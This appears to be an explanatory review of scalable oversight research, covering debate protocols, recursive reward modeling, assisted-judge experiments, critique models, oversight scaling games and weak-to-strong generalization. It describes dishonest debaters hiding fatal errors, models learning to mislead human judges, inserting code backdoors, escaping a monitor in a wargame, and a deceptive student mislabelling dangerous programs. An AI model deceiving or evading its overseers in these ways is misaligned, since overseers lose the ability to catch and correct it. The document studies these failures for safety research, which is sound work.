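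*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*. After trying debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix, and thought the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation" for both debate and amplification (quoted from BlueDot Narrated's audio version, *Debate Update*).

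*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. To train a model to write contracts, for example, a company could show its human raters a fixed number of sentences from each contract, whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

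The result also extends to judgments on which people disagree. In one example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. One debater, Alice, estimates that 75% of people would say a particular study is flawed. If the other debater, Bob, objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome raises that figure. The number of human judgments needed now also depends on how much a small shift in people's opinions could change the final outcome. If the outcome is very sensitive to such shifts, debate no longer reduces that number.

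This narrows the range of tasks to those where a person with enough patience could check the entire argument. The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and it leaves open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to splitting a claim into parts. Alice still splits the claim, but Bob now only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that part. Her reward is proportional to his error, provided she got its direction right.

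Having Bob estimate probabilities removes most of what Alice gains by hiding an error. Suppose she splits a false claim into 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

Bob's caution can also defeat honest arguments. If a correct proof depends on every one of its 100 steps, modest doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict survives even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed.

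Let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is (about 4 in the drug example) and let *d* be the number of levels of splitting. If Alice is honest, knows the answers and has a stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions. For any strategy she might use, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce with more computation. So Alice does best by being right. This upper limit holds even when her argument is unstable. The protocol then rejects some true claims, which makes the system less useful, but it doesn't teach the model to win with false ones.

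The theorem has practical limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Bob needs effort comparable to Alice's, but their bound includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. They treat *q* as a small constant, and a real Bob might need far less effort than the bound allows. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

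### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In each round, an agent from the previous round helps the user evaluate outcomes. A reward model learns from the user's judgments, and a new agent trains to score well on that reward model.

Suppose a company wants to train an agent to write large programs. In the first round, it trains agents for small jobs that its engineers can judge without help. One explains what a single function does, another writes tests for it, and a third looks for security holes. In the second round, an engineer uses these agents to compare two versions of a module, and her comparisons train an agent that writes modules. In the third round, she uses the module-writing agent and the earlier ones to evaluate complete programs.

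Recursive reward modeling works only if each round makes the next evaluation easy enough. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and they hope this will let users work up from simple tasks to general ones. But they note that checking a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, so they suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to produce.

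The agents in recursive reward modeling can also find solutions that neither the overseer nor her helpers would have thought of. In the simplest form of amplification, X imitates answers that the overseer and her helpers have already produced. In recursive reward modeling, the engineer and her helpers only have to recognize a good program when the new agent writes one. This also gives the agent more room to find programs that merely look good to them. Christiano and colleagues expect many applications of amplification to use a reward in this way too, so the two methods may end up similar.

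### Average and worst-case quality of the signal

Mistakes can build up from round to round. In the permutation example, suppose X adds an error rate of δ each time it learns to imitate the amplified system. A two-step answer then goes wrong with probability δ. A four-step answer relies on two of these and adds another δ, for a total of at most 3δ. In general, after *n* rounds,

$$e_n \le 2e_{n-1} + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_n \le (2^n - 1)\,\delta.$$

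After six rounds the error is at most 63δ. If δ is 0.1%, X gets at most 6.3% of the 64-step questions wrong. If δ is 1%, the limit is 63%. After twenty rounds the limit exceeds 100% in both cases, so it no longer constrains the error. Christiano and colleagues found only slight losses of accuracy from one level to the next. Their overseer helped by refusing to answer when the subanswers were inconsistent.

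If a model answered 37% of questions correctly where guessing succeeds once in 64 tries, someone who wanted a more capable model would call that progress, and could perhaps find other ways to filter out the wrong answers. But a model that is wrong 63% of the time would be too unreliable to trust, and its results would give very little assurance that it does what people intend.

The same is true of judges. Let *Q*(*x*) be the true quality of an output *x* and *R*(*x*) the score that the assisted judge gives it. Training pushes the model toward the output *x*\* with the highest score. If the judge is never off by more than ε, then

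$$Q(x^*) \;\ge\; \max_x Q(x) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so the model's choice is nearly the best available. If she is off by ε only on average, no such guarantee exists. Suppose she scores 999 programs correctly and gives the highest score of all to one that leaks customer records. Her average error is tiny, and she has still chosen the leak.

Training that compares a few programs at a time will rarely come across the one program in 1,000 that the judge overrates, and the other 999 scores will make the model a better programmer. A better average signal can therefore be enough to improve capability. But harder training is more likely to find whatever the judge overrates, and then the software gets worse for customers as well. Wen and colleagues saw approval rise without any real gain in correctness, which leaves a model neither safer nor more capable.

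The safety guarantee sought in the debate papers concerns *equilibrium*, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters are honest there, but real training reaches equilibrium only approximately, if at all. They describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, so that one can then win by lying again. A model in this cycle might still answer most questions better than it did before training.

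Even the 2025 theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is about averages. They prove that the payoffs favor correct answers, so that at equilibrium Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, provided she knows the answers and has stable arguments. They say they do not prove that the judge can always tell which debater is right. If a few of the questions are about whether a program is safe to run, Alice could get all of those wrong and the theorem would still hold.

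## Experiments on assisted judges

Debate and amplification both assume that a weak judge decides more accurately with AI help than without it. Researchers can test this without training a model on the verdicts. They give a judge (a person or a small model) questions with known answers, let an AI system help, and count the correct verdicts.

### Sandwiching

An experiment on assisted judges needs a judge who can't check the work alone and someone else who knows the answers and can mark the results. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, which meets both conditions. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice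 from a language model trained on a great deal of medical research, some of it debunked.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that replaced the experts with multiple-choice tests and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. One test, MMLU, consists largely of exam questions for students and professionals. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the story. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

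| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had unaided. But the results for each test cover only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each test for scoring too well unaided (84% on one, 89% on the other), because sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, which an overseer of a superhuman system could not do. When the four participants' combined vote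 on an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

The participants may not have been judging the model's answers at all. Suppose someone knows a share *k* of the answers, knows which ones she knows, and takes the model's word for the rest. If the model is right about those with probability *m*, her accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,m.$$

A person who scores 57.2% on four-option questions, guessing whenever she doesn't know, knows about 43% of the answers. With *m* at 57.2%, the formula gives 75.6%, almost exactly people's score on MMLU with the model's help. On QuALITY it gives 72%, somewhat below the actual 76.8%. Participants there often checked the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking it up in the story.

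*Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of the MMLU conversations that fits this explanation. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. If people gained mainly by contributing facts the model lacked, the gain will shrink as models learn those facts.

The same researchers then chose questions on which most people had little to contribute, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their 192 participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

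In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 similar questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a GPT-4-written list of points to check. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a second round that paid $15 for every correct verdict. Participants seem to have treated support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. It could affect real oversight even before any method is applied, because people evaluating a powerful model will usually expect it to be right.

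### Critiques

An assistant can also look for faults in an answer and leave the verdict to the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers evaluated answers with the help of model-written critiques. They found more flaws, including critical ones, and rated the answers lower, in about the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The model had learned from the same pool of labelers, so the method partly made people more careful at work they could already do.

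In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. On code with naturally occurring language model errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

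The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to make a mistake she would not have made alone. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did by itself and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A critique conveys only what the critic puts into words. A model might reliably rank a faulty program below a sound one and still be unable to point to the fault, or it might detect the fault and leave it out of the critique. To measure how much of the critic's ability the critique passes on to the judge, researchers need to compare how well the critic separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the judge does so after reading the critique.

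In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score averages how well it recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones, so it can't score well by approving everything.

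The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so little of the critic's information was lost. The rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 points, and they rejected hardly any more correct ones. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful approval the worse mistake in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

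In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge often summarized the critique without checking it. One of these judges did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and one of the gains fell from 14 points to about 7 when the judge received simpler instructions. Rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing, so a developer who wants better labels could use one critique instead of a full debate.

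It is unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier work on self-critique found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticize.

### Debate and what to compare it with

Studies of debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In the standard version, experimenters randomly assign the consultant the right or wrong answer, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75%, which is much harder to beat. A third baseline is a judge who answers without help.

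In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate beat standard consultancy, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Having an opponent therefore seems to make persuasiveness help the judge rather than mislead them, at least when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge hasn't seen. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment.

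*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat standard consultancy on every task but had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate than with open consultancy when the supervised model was wrong, and worse when it was right. A developer whose model is mostly right might therefore reasonably prefer open consultancy.

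These results are two years old, and the models have improved greatly since. In the latest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and eight language models on statements about little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements in three short turns each, one defending the true statement and the other the false one.

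Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate helped, but its judges started below chance and finished only moderately above it. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

Accuracy also rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when the researchers kept only the most confident 28% or so of verdicts. A developer could train on those verdicts alone, but someone deciding whether a system is safe to release can't skip the low-confidence cases.

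Debate had mixed effects on language models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it would have done better without the debate. When panels of identical models discussed a case after the debate, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Mixed panels did better, but the researchers changed both the models and their assigned personas, so the cause is uncertain.

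Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge information it lacks and when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. They note that Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The human judges don't easily fit this pattern, since they were probably the furthest behind the debaters and still benefited.

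The weakest judges may do better with advisers who cooperate than with advisers who debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and presented a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. The method also gives a judge who relies on the consensus little protection if both advisers are deceptive.

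### As the gap widens

A result for one judge and one model says little about oversight of a much stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of success changes with the gap. They set up four games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
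- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector tries to spot hidden functions in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI system from escaping from a fictional company.

They rated the models in each role with Elo scores, the system chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

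where *E* is a player's rating in that game and the subscripts stand for Houdini and Guard. A Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. More capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than inspectors. That was mainly because more of the stronger models' backdoors worked, since a working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect.

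A developer could also proceed in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

$$p_{\text{win}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. But smaller steps make each stage easier, so several stages can be better than one.

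With the best number of stages and a final model 400 general Elo points above the first Guard, the predicted success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is only slightly above chance, since a judge who guesses at random wins half of all debates. The predicted rates generally fall as the gap grows, approaching 50% for Debate.

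These figures are extrapolations from simple games, in which the models deceived because they were instructed to. *Confirmation bias* also raises a doubt about the encouraging trend in Debate. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers. Showing that they were better at evaluating arguments would require questions that get harder as the judges improve.

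### Honest errors and induced errors

Suppose a reviewer approves a program that leaks customer records. The model that wrote the program may have missed the leak too, in which case both made an honest error. Or the model may have arranged the code and its explanation to make her miss the leak, in which case it induced her error. Any developer wants to fix honest errors because they make the product worse. The distinctive safety purpose of oversight is to prevent induced errors, which can get worse as the model becomes more knowledgeable.

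A single accuracy figure can hide both. If a model is right with probability *a*, the judge's accuracy is

$$a \cdot \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{right}] \;+\; (1-a)\cdot \Pr[\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}].$$

When the model is usually right, the first term dominates. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time scores 75% and catches no errors. The second term matters most for safety. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their overall accuracy was not clearly better, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. This comparison was exploratory, but the result resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw with open consultancy.

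The studies of critiques mostly concern honest errors. CriticGPT's 63% comes from mistakes that models made naturally, and Elasky and colleagues let both the solver and the critic argue for what they believed. Bowman and colleagues used an assistant trained to be helpful, and its false claims misled people though no one had asked it to deceive them. These experiments show that assistance can produce better labels. Such labels are necessary for safety, but a company would want them just to improve its product.

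The experiments with assigned sides come closer to testing induced error. In the standard consultancy and debate experiments of Khan et al., Kenton et al. and Carro et al., a model had to defend a falsehood about half the time, and Engels et al. told their Houdinis to deceive. The clearest example is the finding that stronger consultants made the judge less accurate, since stronger advice aimed at the right answer should have made the judge more accurate. Debate countered this effect in the same study, which is the best evidence here for using debate as a safety method.

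A model assigned a side to argue is only a stand-in for a deceptive model. Developers train their models to be truthful, so the models may argue for falsehoods less effectively than a deceptive model would. The experimenter also chooses the false statements in advance, whereas a deceptive model could look for the claims on which a particular judge is easiest to fool. Carro and colleagues therefore say that their results concern average cases, not the worst ones. The small models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval learned to mislead without being told to, but the judges in that study had no AI help.

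Some of the methods that worked on honest errors would probably fail against deception. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions, pieced together the truth by asking in different ways, or did both. A model good at deceiving them would have kept its answers consistent.

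## Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues trained stronger models on the faulty labels of a weak judge that received no help. They wanted to find out whether the models would copy the judge's errors or outperform it.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Nobody can yet run this experiment with people and a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

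For each task, the team did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on half of the data, with correct labels. This *weak supervisor* then labeled the other half and made some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels instead. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of the best the large model can do at the task.

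*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 81%. The student has closed 21 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.7, or 70%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as one trained on correct labels would have a PGR of 1.

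The experiment needs no human participants and works with any two models and any task with known answers. This made it convenient enough for researchers to give the problem to AI agents in 2026.

### Results on three kinds of task

The first set of tasks came from 22 standard language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions, so that guessing scores 50%. When a model about as good as GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap.

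The second task was chess. The student saw the moves of a game so far and had to give the best next move. When the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40%. With the smallest supervisors, it was close to zero. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger.

The third task was reward modeling with OpenAI's ChatGPT data, where the student had to predict which of two answers a person preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student.

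The student beat its supervisor in almost every combination, although it had learned only from the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues still concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, because much of the gap remained.

They then tried to close more of the performance gap. In chess, weak supervision worked better when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, so they tried *bootstrapping*. The supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. With two models in between, the student's accuracy kept rising with its size instead of leveling off. Bootstrapping helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling, where the difference in size between supervisor and student had mattered less.

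For reward modeling, extra pretraining on ChatGPT conversations, without data on which answers people had preferred, raised the student's PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. However, people or stronger models had written some of the answers in those conversations, so the student may have gained more than familiarity with the subject.

### Why a student can outdo its supervisor

A student can do better than its labels if it cannot predict the errors in them. Suppose that on some group of similar questions the supervisor is right with probability *r* and its mistakes fall at random. The student's best guess at the next label is then the correct answer, provided that

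$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With enough examples, a supervisor that is right only 60% of the time could train a student that is right every time, provided the supervisor's mistakes are random. But if the supervisor is always right about short questions and always wrong about long ones, the student can predict every label by learning to make the same mistakes. If it does, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is zero, even though this supervisor may be just as accurate overall as the first.

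Burns and colleagues flipped enough correct labels to match a weak model's accuracy, choosing them at random in one version and by question length in another. Students trained with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained with errors on the longest questions began copying the mistakes much sooner. Results varied widely between types of error, even though all the label sets were equally accurate.

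Real supervisors' errors lie somewhere in between. When the gap was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels, which a real overseer wouldn't have. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this either, because with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly copies its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of distillation, in which one language model learns from another's outputs, where adding more labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

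More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorize those mistakes. The errors of smaller models seem rather hard for pretrained models to learn, at least from a limited amount of data.

### The confidence loss

The most successful method on the language tasks lets the student disagree. A *loss* is the quantity that training tries to make small, and in ordinary fine-tuning it measures how far the student's answers are from the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

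$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

Here *f* is the probability the student gives to "yes", *f*_w is the supervisor's probability, and *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that miss their target. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. The two terms together are equivalent to training the student on a single mixed target,

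$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f.$$

Suppose the supervisor gives an 80% chance that an answer to a science question is correct, while the student gives it 30%. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 80%. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student slightly further from the supervisor.

The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so at first the student learns what the task is from the supervisor alone. The cutoff for rounding also moves, so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes". Otherwise the student might become confident by giving the same answer to everything.

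The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. It made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes and reduced the decline late in training. However, it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and its cutoff is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. Simpler ideas, such as adding noise to the labels, helped little.

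The method works by favoring the student's answer when it differs from the supervisor's. The student's answer is likely to be better if the student has more knowledge and no tendency to mislead its supervisor.

### Recovered capability or a trustworthy classifier

Burns and colleagues subtitled their paper *Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision*, and they want the supervisor only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". If that works, developers can use abilities they couldn't have supervised.

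Suppose the task in the earlier example was to decide whether a program leaks customer records. A PGR of 0.7 means to a software company that cheap, faulty labels have brought out most of a large model's security capability, and to a safety team that the classifier catches leaks its human supervisors would miss.

The safety team has more to worry about, though, because the classifier is still wrong about 19 programs in 100, and PGR doesn't depend on which ones. They may all be leaks of a kind that also fooled the supervisor, and a model that trains against the classifier could learn to write them. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models. They didn't train an assistant on them, and they left to future work the question of whether the classifiers would stay accurate during such training.

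"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" answers the capability reading by saying the goal is to elicit particular abilities that help with alignment. These include judging whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a system has followed its instructions, and whether code has a security hole or a backdoor. Ideally, the resulting model would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. If not, people could still consult it by hand. But the experiments only partly support this aim. Four of the 22 language datasets are about ethics, and the reward modeling task is close to real alignment work, though most of the other datasets test ordinary language understanding.

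The plan also makes assumptions about the student, mainly that pretrained models will be "highly intelligent but not highly agentic", with no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive anybody. A student with such goals could deliberately label a dangerous program safe whenever the supervisor couldn't tell. The plan further assumes that concepts such as honesty come naturally to the model, and that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. Burns and colleagues list these assumptions so that people can test them, and don't claim that all of them are true.

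They also expected the work to be useful right away. If GPT-4 could learn to follow instructions from GPT-3-level supervision alone, aligning it would be simpler and cheaper, and they would take this as a sign that the research was on the right track. But they warned that alignment research often fails by prioritizing immediate usefulness over methods that will still work on much stronger models.

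### Easier conditions than the real problem

Weak-to-strong training gave its poorest results on reward modeling, and Burns and colleagues didn't know why. A developer trying to build more capable products would especially want the method to work there, because reward models guide the training of commercial assistants. The poor results therefore count against reading the 2023 work as a capability breakthrough. They are also bad news for safety, since developers now supervise a model's behavior mostly through reward models.

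Another problem is that future students may be much better at imitating their supervisors than the models in these experiments, which had not been trained to predict the errors of smaller models. A language model trained on human writing learns to predict what people will say, including when they are wrong. If people label statements as true or false, "this is true" and "people would think this is true" fit the labels equally well. A student that learns the second will repeat human mistakes, however capable it is.

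To test an extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to each question, as a remark that it thought the answer was correct or incorrect. The student could then reproduce the label just by repeating the remark. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. So the student still had the knowledge, but training no longer brought it out.

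The experiments may also have been too easy because of *pretraining leakage*. The student models were pretrained on huge amounts of human writing, which probably included questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. The pretraining data had in effect already shown them the performance that the weak labels were supposed to bring out. No such text exists for superhuman work, so a future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. For the same reason, a high PGR on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the method could elicit abilities nobody has demonstrated.

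Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this leakage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised newer DINO vision models, which had learned from unlabeled images.

| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The effect therefore doesn't depend on the student having seen the labels before. But people are good at recognizing objects in photographs, so this task doesn't show whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that no person has.

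A real overseer might do better to use only labels she can trust, which will mostly be for easy problems. The chess puzzles have difficulty ratings, which allowed a test of this. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Newer models and better labels

Several teams have since repeated the experiment on open models. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families, in which the largest students had 14 and 13 billion parameters. They measured success more strictly, counting only improvement over the student's score before any training:

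$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{student before}}.$$

For modern models, the result depends heavily on whether improvement is measured from the supervisor's score or from the student's own score before training. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the smallest OLMo2 model, which scored 43.1% on average, supervised the largest. The largest scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Measured from its own starting score, the student recovered 12% of what correct labels would have added. The PGR formula measures from the supervisor's score and gives 83%, but the student had already closed 81% of that gap before training.

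PGR can therefore be high even when weak supervision has contributed very little. Burns and colleagues saw hints of the same problem in 2023, when some of their chess students scored lower after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they had with no training. A developer who only wants a more capable model should ask what the training added. Oversight requires the supervisor to contribute something, so someone studying it also needs to know how much of a contribution the supervisor made.

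Weak labels helped the Qwen3 models much more. They raised the largest student from 79.4% to 86.0%, which is 87% of the gain from correct labels, which raised it to 87.0%. On hard mathematics problems, a teacher that solved only about 4% of the test problems still raised a larger student from 18.9% to 26.0%. A teacher that weak can hardly have taught the student much mathematics, so the training more likely brought out an ability the student already had.

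Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved on this by discarding bad labels. They trained a small network, the trust function, to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right, then trained the student only on the most trusted labels. Recovery for the largest OLMo2 student rose from 12% to 96%. On the multiple-choice questions, the results were statistically as good as with correct labels in five of eight teacher-student pairings, better in one and worse in two. The improved student could also become the next teacher, and the gains added up over several rounds, so the method closely resembles the bootstrapping in chess.

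The trust function first needs questions with correct labels, though they can come from an easier or better-studied source than the target task. It carried over to new questions of the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It would also be hard to use on the original problem, where the weak teacher is a person, because nobody can read out a person's internal activity in this way.

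Developers could instead look inside the strong student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. A version trained only on science questions also worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels.

### What the student already knows

If weak labels work by eliciting knowledge, the student must already have that knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using students saved at different points in pretraining, with 154 versions of one model and 317 of another, each with about 7 billion parameters. A model with about 1 billion parameters supervised each version in judging which answers were more helpful or more harmless. Very early versions, including about the first 15 of one model, did no better than their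 supervisor. After that, students improved as pretraining continued and eventually leveled off.

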